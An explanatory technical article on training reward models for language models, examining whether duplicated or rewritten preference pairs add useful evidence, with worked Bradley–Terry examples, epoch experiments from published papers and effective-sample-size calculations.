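# Duplicated and Rewritten Preference Data in Reward-Model Training: Volume against Diversity

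## What are reward models trained on, and how can that data be enlarged?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. It should give higher scores to responses that people, or a judge standing in for people, would prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, build reward models because training needs judgements on far more responses than annotators could read.

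The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the language model's responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Errors in the reward model are especially harmful in RLHF because training pushes the language model towards anything that earns a high score, including text that is merely long or neatly formatted.

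### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the canonical form of the data. The label may come from a person, an automatic check against a known answer, or another language model acting as judge.

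The label gives an order and nothing else. It contains no information about what score either response deserves, so training has to get numbers out of comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It works with the margin, m, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The probability that the chosen response wins is then

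σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where σ is the logistic function, and the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(m)

with the natural logarithm. At a margin of 0 the reward model has no opinion: σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. At a margin of 2 the predicted probability is 0.881 and the loss falls to 0.127. If the model has the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the loss is 2.127.

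Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which drives the margins up. The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between its two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 101. As the margin grows, further increases reduce the loss by much less. Going from a margin of 0 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.566, and going from 2 to 4 lowers it by only a further 0.109. The loss never reaches zero, so training still favors a wider margin on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

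### Why preference pairs are scarce

A human annotator has to read both responses in a preference pair, and often check them. In one labeling effort at the company Skywork AI, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 20 annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At that pace, about nine months of work would have produced roughly 100,000 labels. Annotation was slower in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, where professional annotators completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day.

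Human-labelled datasets are small as a result. HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer3 about 40,000. The reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, was trained on 82,000 pairs, including some that the developers generated themselves.

The labels are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Agreement between different people varies with the task. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, two annotators judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. Better instructions help somewhat. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images as well as text, used clearer instructions to raise the rate of unanimous verdicts on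 correctness from 0.61 to 0.75. But it had three experts judge each example at $250 an hour, which is a slow and expensive way to get reliable labels.

Language models can write and label pairs much more cheaply than people can. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one at between one and two cents. Large collections of pairs therefore exist, but their quality is mixed. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) warn of spam, bot-generated responses and inconsistent judgements. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting set, the reward model barely improved, whereas pairs filtered and relabelled with human guidance kept raising its scores. Pairs with trustworthy labels are therefore in short supply, and a developer who has some has good reason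 to try to make fuller use of them.

### Enlarging a single pair

In an invented example, the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" The chosen response is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The rejected response is the same sentence with "three" instead of "ten", which would leave the yolk runny. A developer could add any of the following pairs to the training set.

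| Addition | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | About three minutes, then cool it in cold water. |
| Paraphrase of both sides | Boil it for roughly ten minutes and chill it in cold water. | Boil it for roughly three minutes and chill it in cold water. |
| Rewrite in another style | • Boil: 10 min • Cool: cold water | • Boil: 3 min • Cool: cold water |
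| New response | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Boil it until it floats. |

Volume is the number of training examples, counting copies and rewrites, and every row of the table raises it from one to two. Diversity is how much the examples differ. They can differ in several ways, so calling a dataset "more diverse" is informative only if the kind of diversity is specified. The duplicate adds no diversity, the paraphrase adds diversity of wording, the bulleted version adds diversity of style, and the floating egg adds diversity of responses. The developer could also write a new prompt, such as one about potatoes, but would then need two new responses and a new label.

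Rewriting, which covers both the paraphrase and the bulleted version, is attractive because it reuses the original label, whereas a new response needs a new judgement. Ten minutes is plainly a better answer than waiting for the egg to float, but a person or model would have to judge whether three minutes is too before that pair could go into the training set.

The reused label is correct only if the chosen response is still the better one after rewriting. This condition, called label preservation, is easy to break. A careless rewriter might change both cooking times to "a few minutes", leaving two equally vague answers. A language model might correct "three" to "ten", leaving two equally good ones. In both cases, the training set would still mark one response as better, although neither is.

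The preference in a real pair can depend on a detail just as small. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one mentions sharks, whales and dolphins, so its apparent fault is that it names three. The paper's paraphrase keeps all three animals, but a paraphrase that left out whales would have removed the fault.

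A rewrite can preserve the label even if it changes the meaning or quality of each response. Wu and colleagues also put quotation marks around both responses, which arguably makes both worse, but equally so, and the ranking should stay the same. Changing only one response is riskier, because the change itself can predict the label. If a rewriter put only the chosen responses into bullet points, a reward model could lower its loss by learning to look for bullet points instead of learning anything about the content of the responses. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a response better is called a surface cue. Wu and colleagues note that small training sets make reward models particularly prone to this kind of overfitting.

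### How developers test a reward model

The easiest way to test a reward model is to keep some preference pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. This accuracy ignores the size of the difference between the two scores, so a model that is barely right on every pair does as well as one that is right by a wide margin. Noisy labels also limit accuracy, because a model can't be expected to match judgements that the annotators themselves would not repeat. When the data is enlarged by rewriting, the developer has to set the test pairs aside first, or paraphrases of the training pairs will end up in the test.

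Benchmarks are fixed public sets of such comparisons. The best known is RewardBench, published by Nathan Lambert and colleagues in 2024, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Top models now score above 90% on it, and differences among high scores have become much less informative. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that moving from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original. In most of its categories, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Most of the prompts were written by humans and had not appeared in earlier tests.

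Developers ultimately care about the text a language model produces, and benchmark scores for reward models predict its quality only in some settings. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidate responses on a range of tasks. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly, at 0.87, with the quality of the responses the models picked. The relationship was much weaker for RLHF, which they tested by using 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but among the decent ones a higher benchmark score made little difference. High-scoring reward models often failed to help at all when they were built on a different base from the language model being trained.

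*R-Align* (2026) reports something similar for generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of returning only a score. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.366 with the results of RLHF. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation, so the figure probably understates how useful accuracy is. Still, a gain of a point or two in accuracy does not prove that an enlarged dataset leads to better text.

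### Volume and wording change together

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs and uses a language model to paraphrase each one three times. A reward model trained on all 4,000 pairs turns out better than one trained on the original 1,000. Seeing each comparison in several wordings may have helped, but the better model also had four times as many examples and, if both runs made the same number of passes over their data, took four times as many training steps. The extra steps alone could also have helped, since Malik and colleagues found that a second pass over the same pairs sometimes improves a reward model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from the varied wording or the additional training.

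Published experiments often change the amount of training and the content of the data together. *TARS* (2025) tests augmentation for a model that handles both images and text, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training set grows from 4,800 pairs to as many as six times that number while the number of passes stays fixed, so the number of updates grows in proportion. Any gain from augmentation could therefore come from the content of the added pairs or from the extra updates. This doesn't weaken the paper's argument that a different method beats augmentation even when augmentation has the extra data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) expands a training set of about 60,000 pairs to roughly 3.5 times its size. Some additions are neutral rewrites and others deliberately raise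 or lower the quality of a response, so the content of the comparisons changes along with their number. Wu and colleagues compare standard training with training on added paraphrases, but their main comparison has no run on exact copies.

New responses raise the same difficulty. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, enlarged a set of 1,000 pairs to two, four and eight times its size. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 responses, which a separate, stronger reward model then scored. With newly written responses, the average score rose from 1.49 on the original data to 1.93 at eight times the size. In another run, they enlarged the set by adding random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each response. The score rose only from 1.43 to 1.46 at eight times the size, which suggests that volume alone does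 not explain the gain from new responses. But adding noise is not quite the same as duplicating data, and the noise may have done harm that offset a benefit from the extra volume. A run on exact copies, matched for size and training steps, would have shown whether volume helps on its own.

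## What does a reward model learn from duplicated pairs?

A copy of a preference pair contains no new judgement, and adding copies doesn't change the training objective, but it usually affects the trained reward model because a longer dataset also means more updates.

### Copies act like extra passes

Suppose a training set has N pairs with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, and a developer copies every pair until there are k of each. The total loss is k times as large, but so is the number of examples, and k cancels in the average:

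(kℓ₁ + … + kℓ_N) / kN = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N) / N

This holds for every setting of the model's parameters, so a setting that minimises the average loss on the original data also minimises it on the copied data.

Training approaches the minimum in small steps, though. After each batch of data, it moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch. With 1,000 pairs and batches of 50, one epoch (a full pass over the data) makes 20 updates. With four copies of every pair, one epoch makes 80, the same as four epochs on the original data.

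The two procedures order the pairs slightly differently. Training for four epochs goes through every pair once before repeating any, whereas a shuffled set of copies can put the same pair in consecutive batches, or twice in one batch. The developer would also have to match the learning rate, which controls the size of each update and usually shrinks towards the end of a run. With those settings matched, copying every pair k times should give nearly the same reward model as training for k epochs, so experiments on the number of epochs are good evidence about uniform duplication.

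### One pair, four updates

The smallest possible reward model has one parameter, the margin m on a single pair. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss at m is −(1 − σ(m)), so an update with step size 1 increases the margin by 1 − σ(m), which is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response.

| Updates on the pair | Margin | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
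| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.219 |

The predicted preference rises from 0.62 after one update to 0.80 after four, and all of that confidence rests on one annotator's single decision. Four annotators who judged the pair independently and agreed would have produced the same four updates and the same 0.80. Their agreement is much better evidence, but the loss makes no distinction between four judgements and one judgement used four times. (Statisticians would say that the copies leave the effective sample size at one.)

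The margin would keep growing with more updates, because no finite margin minimises the loss on this pair. After 100 updates it would be about 4.6, with a predicted preference of 0.99. Real reward models behave similarly, since a large language model has enough parameters to fit most of its training pairs. In practice, the result depends on how far training gets before it stops, which duplication changes.

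The copies have this effect only if they lead to separate updates. If all four were in one batch, their average gradient would equal the gradient of a single copy, and the margin would move only to 0.50.

A reward model can overfit when the same responses recur in different pairs, even if no pair is repeated. This happened when OpenAI's researchers built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four responses, for example, make six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single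 batch element, so that the comparisons contributed to the same update. This also saves computation, because the model can score each of the four responses once instead of scoring two responses for each of six pairs.

### Copying only some of the pairs

If the developer copies some pairs more than others, the cancellation fails. When pair i appears wᵢ times, the average loss becomes

(w₁ℓ₁ + … + w_Nℓ_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

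which is a weighted average, with the number of copies as the weight. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs concern safety and the developer includes each of those ten times. Safety pairs then make up 1,000 of 1,900 examples, and their share of the loss rises from 10% to 53%. This can be a sensible way to emphasise rare or trustworthy pairs. It can also happen by accident, when a developer merges collections that overlap.

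Duplicating some labels more than others can change the preference a reward model learns. If two annotators disagree about the same two responses, the training set contains the pair once in each direction, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 0. If one annotator's label appeared three times and the other's once, the loss would be lowest at a predicted preference of 0.75, or a margin of about 1.10. Tripling both labels would leave the minimum at a margin of 0.

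Uniform copying can also shift the minimum if the training objective includes a penalty, such as one on large parameters. With a penalty P added to the *summed* loss, k copies give

k(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N) + P = k × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N + P/k)

so the penalty is effectively k times weaker. In the one-parameter model, a penalty of m²/8 on a single pair puts the best margin at 1.04, a predicted preference of 0.74. With four copies, the best margin is 1.97 and the predicted preference 0.88. The penalty is there to keep the model cautious when evidence is thin, and the copies make the evidence look four times as thick. If the developer adds the penalty to the average loss instead, k cancels as before and the balance stays the same.

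### When more passes help

For years, researchers usually trained reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, and some still do. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which trains reward models on synthetic pairs of good and harmful advice, uses a single epoch. Malik and colleagues tested this practice by training reward models for one, two and three epochs. The table gives their RewardBench 2 scores for one base model and one preference dataset at three learning rates.

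| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch added about three points at the two lower learning rates, but each extra epoch at the highest rate lowered the score by about three points. This fits the idea that repetition helps when training would otherwise stop too early. One epoch at the middle rate scored about the same as two at the lowest, so the second epoch partly made up for small steps. That may not be the whole explanation, because two epochs at the middle rate beat every single-epoch run in the table.

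The benefit was smaller in the other setups. A second epoch raised the score from 65.6 to 66.7 on a different preference dataset, and from 63.4 to 63.7 with a different base model. Two runs by Malik and colleagues with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so gains of that size could be due to chance. A third epoch never beat the second on average score, and the researchers dropped it from their later experiments. They kept two epochs as an option, and eight of their eighteen best models used it.

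The harm from training for too many epochs also depended on how the reward model was used. At the highest learning rate, going from one epoch to three lowered the average best-of-N sampling score from 51.5 to 48.0, while the score of the language model trained with PPO fell only from 60.7 to 60.2.

### Better on one test, worse on another

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training loss that accounts for how strongly people prefer one response to another. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models for two and three epochs. The data came from MultiPref, a set of human preferences in which four annotators judged each comparison. After removing long texts, test pairs and ties, the researchers had roughly 5,800 training pairs. They repeated each run with 30 random seeds, so the results are unusually careful evidence about the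 effect of a third epoch.

| Share of training data used | MultiPref test, 2 epochs | MultiPref test, 3 epochs | RewardBench 2, 2 epochs | RewardBench 2, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.8 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| 50% | 74.2 | 71.2 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 74.2 | 70.9 | 51.1 | 52.6 |

On the full data, the third epoch lowered the score on held-out MultiPref pairs by 3.3 points, far more than the uncertainty of about half a point on each figure. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 1.5 points, but the uncertainties there were 2.0 and 1.0 points, so that gain could be noise. The rise from 77.8 to 78.4 on the original RewardBench could also be noise. With half the data, the third epoch raised the RewardBench 2 score by 4.6 points, which is much less likely to be noise. A smaller training set means fewer updates per epoch, so it makes sense that a third epoch helped more there.

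Kaufmann and colleagues found that the gain on RewardBench 2 came mostly from its Focus category, which tests whether a reward model can spot responses that don't address the prompt. They suggest that the third epoch taught the model to detect such responses, a skill that carries over to new data, but also made it overfit to other patterns in MultiPref. In their explanation, the first effect raised the Focus score, while the second outweighed it on the MultiPref test.

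This is a hypothesis, but the experiment's design makes the part about overfitting plausible. Each training label was the choice of one randomly selected annotator, while the test labels followed the majority of all four. A model that memorises individual annotators' odd choices will do worse against the majority. The case for three epochs on RewardBench 2 is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used scores on that benchmark as feedback when choosing their training settings, including the number of epochs.

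### Memorised errors and inflated margins

Repetition does the most harm when labels are wrong. Suppose an annotator misclicks and marks the three-minute egg as better for a firm yolk. In the one-parameter model, an update on a pair at a margin of 2 adds 0.12, while an update on a pair at −2 adds 0.88. As training goes on, the pairs that the model ranks correctly therefore have less influence, and a growing share of each update comes from pairs it ranks against their labels. Some of those are difficult pairs worth learning, but others are misclicks. The model can fit a misclick only by learning something peculiar to that pair, such as an unusual phrase, or by learning a false rule about eggs.

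*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) offers some evidence that unreliable preference pairs harm reward-model training. The paper sorts pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust groups by how often a reward model ranks each pair correctly during training and how much the pair's loss varies. The patterns that reward models learned from the robust pairs generalised better, and training on those pairs alone gave better results than training on the full dataset. Uniform duplication repeats all three groups, including the pairs a developer would do better to leave out.

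The strongest warning comes from *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model. *Command A* reports that reward models memorised the data heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch. Cohere instead trained for one epoch in each of two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The learning rate may partly explain the apparent conflict with the two-epoch gains above. Cohere's rate peaked at 0.00004 in the first stage, twice the rate at which Malik and colleagues found that every extra epoch did damage. The comparison is rough because the effect of a learning rate also depends on batch size.

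Even with correct labels, extra updates inflate margins. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens inside the model. A reward model's final layer computes the score from a hidden state, an internal representation of the response. During one epoch of Bradley–Terry training, the overall size of the final layer's weights barely changed, while the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved steadily further apart. The distance also became more uneven across pairs. The researchers argue that this uneven growth makes reward models overconfident on familiar data and unreliable on new prompts and responses.

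They added a penalty that pulls the average score in each batch towards zero, which discourages extreme scores. The penalised reward models agreed more closely with the reference judgements on unseen data. A language model trained with one of these reward models wrote responses 40% shorter and had a win rate 7% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality. The experiment supports the claim that extreme scores are harmful, but it doesn't show how much duplication adds to them because it didn't vary the number of copies.

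Developers can also limit margins through the labels. Cohere trained on soft labels, which give a target probability instead of just a winner. With a target of p, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)), so repeated updates toward that target don't push the margin beyond this value. For a target of 0.8, the limit is 1.39. Cohere used a target of 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which allows a margin of 6.9, and 0.5 for trusted ties, which holds the margin at 0.

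### Copies on both sides of the test split

Duplication can also hide overfitting by putting copies of the same pair in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset contains four copies of every pair, and a developer shuffles them and sets aside 20% for testing. A test pair has no copy in the training set only if its other three copies are also in the test set, which happens about 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Over 99% of the test pairs therefore have an exact copy in the training set. With two copies of each pair, the figure is 80%. A reward model that memorises its training data would then score well on the test, and its test accuracy would keep rising with further epochs while its performance on new data got worse.

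As with rewriting, the remedy is to remove any accidental duplicates and then set the test pairs aside before duplicating the rest. Splitting by prompt is safer than splitting by pair, because different pairs from the same prompt often share a response. Kaufmann and colleagues split MultiPref by comparison, and the dataset has about two comparisons per prompt, so some of their test prompts probably appeared in training too. That overlap should have favoured the three-epoch model, which made more passes over the training data, but that model still did worse on the MultiPref test.

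## What does a reward model learn from rewritten pairs?

An exact copy repeats a comparison the reward model has already seen. A rewritten pair can add a new comparison with the same label, but only if the rewriting changes how the chosen and rejected responses differ. Many rewrites do not change that difference, and some change it in a harmful way.

### From one pair to several

The developer first has to decide which pairs to rewrite. Rewriting all of them is simplest, but in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paraphrased only the most important examples in their text-classification data. They estimated importance using the results of a classifier trained on the original data, kept the moderately important examples unchanged and dropped the rest.

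Within a pair, the developer can rewrite the prompt, either response, or both responses. Rewording the prompt is risky because even a small change can affect which answers are correct. If "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" becomes "How long should I boil an egg?", an answer of three minutes is no longer clearly wrong. Rewriting both responses in the same way is usually safest.

The rewriter's output depends on its instructions. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) created test responses in unfamiliar wording by telling GPT-4.1 to preserve all key information and nuance while sharing as few words and phrases with the original as possible. Instructions for a change of style have to specify the style. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which measures how well reward models adapt to different values and preferences, uses a prompt that asks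 for a verbose and a concise version of the same text. *DynaCF* (2026) describes rewrites that strip out style by removing headings, bullets, greetings, repeated sentences and filler. Its code rewrites remove obvious comments but keep warnings and notes on edge cases.

The developer then has to check the rewrites. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their paraphrased responses and found 39 valid. They also had GPT-5 mini compare all 400 paraphrases with the originals, and it flagged 9 (2.25%) as potentially invalid. These results are good, but one failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. The 400 responses formed 200 pairs, and one bad response can spoil a pair, so the nine flagged responses could affect up to 4.5% of the pairs. GPT-5 mini also had only the two texts, without the prompt they answered, so it could judge whether they meant roughly the same thing but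 not which details the prompt made essential.

A stricter check would be to show a judge the prompt and both rewritten responses, and keep the pair only if the judge still prefers the chosen one. This tests the label directly, but it also discards correctly labeled pairs whenever the judge disagrees with the original annotator, and a reward model may learn the most from those pairs.

Finally, the developer mixes the originals with the surviving rewrites, which may be far fewer than the rewriter produced. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the language model generated about 11 times as many examples as were in the original dataset, but less than a quarter of them passed verification and filtering.

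Uneven filtering also changes how much each pair counts. Suppose a developer writes three new versions of each of 1,000 pairs, and the checks reject every rewrite of the 250 pairs whose labels depend on an exact fact. Those 250 pairs fall from 25% of the original dataset to about 8% of the new one, which has 3,250 examples. The developer could restore the balance by adding three exact copies of each of these pairs.

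### How far did the wording move?

The simplest measures of change count shared words. Jaccard dissimilarity is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of words in the two texts. It is 0 if they use exactly the same words and 1 if they have none in common. The chosen egg response, "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water", has nine different words. Its paraphrase, "Boil it for roughly ten minutes and chill it in cold water", has eleven. They share six of the fourteen words that appear in either, so the dissimilarity is 0.57. Developers can make the same calculation with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With two-word runs the dissimilarity is 0.73, because a paraphrase often keeps words while breaking up phrases.

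The chosen and rejected responses differ only in "ten" and "three", so their Jaccard dissimilarity is 0.20. By this measure, the wrong answer is much closer to the right answer than a faithful paraphrase is. Word overlap measures only how much the wording has changed, so checking whether the meaning is the same requires a separate measure.

A common choice is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, used both measures on rewritten Reddit comments of about a dozen words each. They produced some of the rewrites by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. The length ratio in the table is the average ratio of the new word count to the old.

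| Method | Jaccard dissimilarity | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Paraphrase, GPT-4, one at a time | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 | 2.33 |

GPT-4's paraphrases and MarianMT's back-translations changed the words by almost the same amount, but MarianMT's were much less similar in meaning. GPT-4-turbo's back-translations had almost nothing in common with the originals. Adding them to the training data still improved an emotion classifier, perhaps because a comment can lose most of its details and still express embarrassment. A preference label often depends on those details. The DeepL versions changed the wording least and gave the best overall classification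 scores, so greater distance from the original didn't mean better training data.

Wang and colleagues trained a rewriter to produce paraphrases far from the original text. They took sentences with five paraphrases each, marked the paraphrase farthest from the original in embedding space as chosen and the nearest as rejected, and trained the rewriter on those pairs with DPO. Because embeddings encode meaning, the farthest paraphrase is also the one most likely to have changed the meaning. As a check, they computed an affinity score, which falls when the average embedding of a class of texts moves away from its original position. But that average can stay in place while individual texts move in different directions, and preference pairs have no comparable classes to average over. Still, the method improved classification performance by 10.52% on average across 12 datasets, so the rewrites must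 have still matched their labels often enough for that purpose.

Wang and colleagues also measured the diversity of whole datasets, for example by counting distinct words or averaging the distances between examples. Copies add no new words, and good paraphrases usually add some. But these measures don't reflect the difference between the two responses *within* a pair, which is what a reward model learns from.

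### Content and style in a two-feature model

Suppose the chosen response is correct and has bullet points, while the rejected response is wrong and in plain sentences. A very simple reward model describes each response by two numbers, one for content and one for style (here, the amount of formatting). The chosen response is ahead by 1 on each, so the pair differs by (1, 1). The model multiplies the content difference by a weight a and the style difference by a weight b, and adds the results:

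m = a × (content difference) + b × (style difference)

The weights a and b both start at 0. With a step size of 1, an update on one pair adds 1 − σ(m) times the content difference to a, and 1 − σ(m) times the style difference to b.

Training on the original pair, or on any number of copies, updates both weights equally. The data don't show whether the annotator preferred the response for its correct answer or for its bullets, so the model gives equal credit to both.

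Suppose a rewriter swaps the styles, putting the correct answer into plain sentences and the wrong one into bullets. The answers in the new pair differ by (1, −1). In the first update, the original pair raises a and b by the same amount, while the rewritten pair raises a and lowers b by that amount. If both pairs are in the same batch, their effects on b cancel, and only the content weight a grows.

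The test pair differs by (1, −2). The chosen response has better content, but the rejected one has much more formatting, with bold headings as well as bullets. The table shows each model after four updates on batches of two examples. The runs have the same volume and differ only in the second example of the batch.

| Added to the original pair | Content weight | Style weight | Margin on the original pair | Margin on the test pair | Predicted preference for the chosen response on the test pair |
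|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (1, 1) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.15 | −1.08 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase with the style difference intact (1, 1) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.15 | −1.08 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite with both responses in the same style (1, 0) | 1.32 | 0.60 | 1.92 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Rewrite with the styles swapped (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.80 |

The model trained on copies gets the test pair wrong, and repetition makes the mistake worse. Its margin on that pair is −0.5 after one update and −1.08 after four. Swapping the styles fixes the mistake. Putting both responses into the same style also helps, but the original pair still raises the style weight, and the model only just gets the test pair right.

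The model trained on copies also has the largest margin on the original pair. On held-out pairs where the better answer again has bullets, it would have a lower loss than the model trained on swapped styles. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can therefore hide the benefit of rewriting.

Longer training on copies wouldn't solve the problem. Razin and colleagues analysed reward models in which training changes only the final layer. If some weights rank every training pair correctly, training moves the model's weights toward the direction of the smallest weights that give each pair a margin of at least 1. For the pair (1, 1), those smallest weights are (0.5, 0.5), and copies don't change them because they repeat the same condition. Adding the pair (1, −1) changes them to (1, 0), which gives style no weight. Adding (1, 0) has the same effect in the long run, although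 the style weight's share shrinks slowly. The proof assumes one-token responses, and training a real reward model usually changes the hidden states too, so the analysis describes a tendency and can't predict the result of a full training run.

### When a paraphrase acts like a copy

The paraphrase in the second row of the table may share hardly any words with the original. But the better answer still has bullets and the worse one still doesn't, so the paraphrase provides no more evidence than a copy would about whether the preference is due to content or style.

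Razin and colleagues' analysis gives a more general version of this point. When only the final layer changes, an update on one pair alters the score of any other response in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h is the hidden state of the other response, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in the training pair. If rewriting shifts h⁺ and h⁻ by the same amount, their difference stays the same, and so does the direction of the update. A dataset can therefore score well on embedding distance while its rewrites repeat the lessons of the originals. For reward modelling, it would make more sense to measure how much the *difference* between chosen and rejected responses varies.

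A paraphrase can still weaken accidental links to particular words. Suppose the phrase "in short" appears only in the chosen response, so the pair differs by (1, 1, 1) in content, style and the phrase. A paraphrased pair without the phrase differs by (1, 1, 0). Training on both pairs therefore raises the weight on "in short" less than training on two copies of the original would, though content and style still get equal credit.

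How much a paraphrase adds also depends on the kind of reward model. A language model trained with DPO acts as an implicit reward model, scoring a response by how much more likely training has made it. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement with a statement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked those responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the ordinary models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2%. The implicit models had learned about particular words, in a way that made them favour paraphrased disagreement.

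Training on paraphrases would have added almost nothing to the ordinary reward models in this experiment, but it could have corrected a serious error in the implicit ones. Paraphrasing may therefore help DPO more than it helps ordinary reward modelling, although Razin and colleagues didn't train on the paraphrases.

Both ordinary and implicit reward models did worse on longer and more varied responses. Razin and colleagues also trained six base models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. When they paraphrased both responses in the test pairs, average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 68.7% for ordinary reward models and from 64.6% to 57.9% for implicit ones. So paraphrasing can change how even an ordinary reward model ranks two responses, and training on paraphrases could teach it something that copies would not.

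The Bradley–Terry loss only indirectly encourages a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase the same score. It trains the model to rank both the original pair and the paraphrased pair correctly, which the model can do even if the two scores differ. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the difference.

### How much new evidence do the rewrites contain?

If a developer has n pairs in k versions each, the training set has nk examples, but versions of the same pair are not independent. Statisticians handle this kind of clustering with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

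effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between versions of the same pair. With 1,000 pairs in four versions each, the effective sample size is 1,000 when r is 1, as with exact copies, about 1,176 when r is 0.8, and 4,000 when r is 0. As k grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of n/r. When r is 0.8, it would therefore stay below 1,250 even if the developer wrote a hundred versions of every pair.

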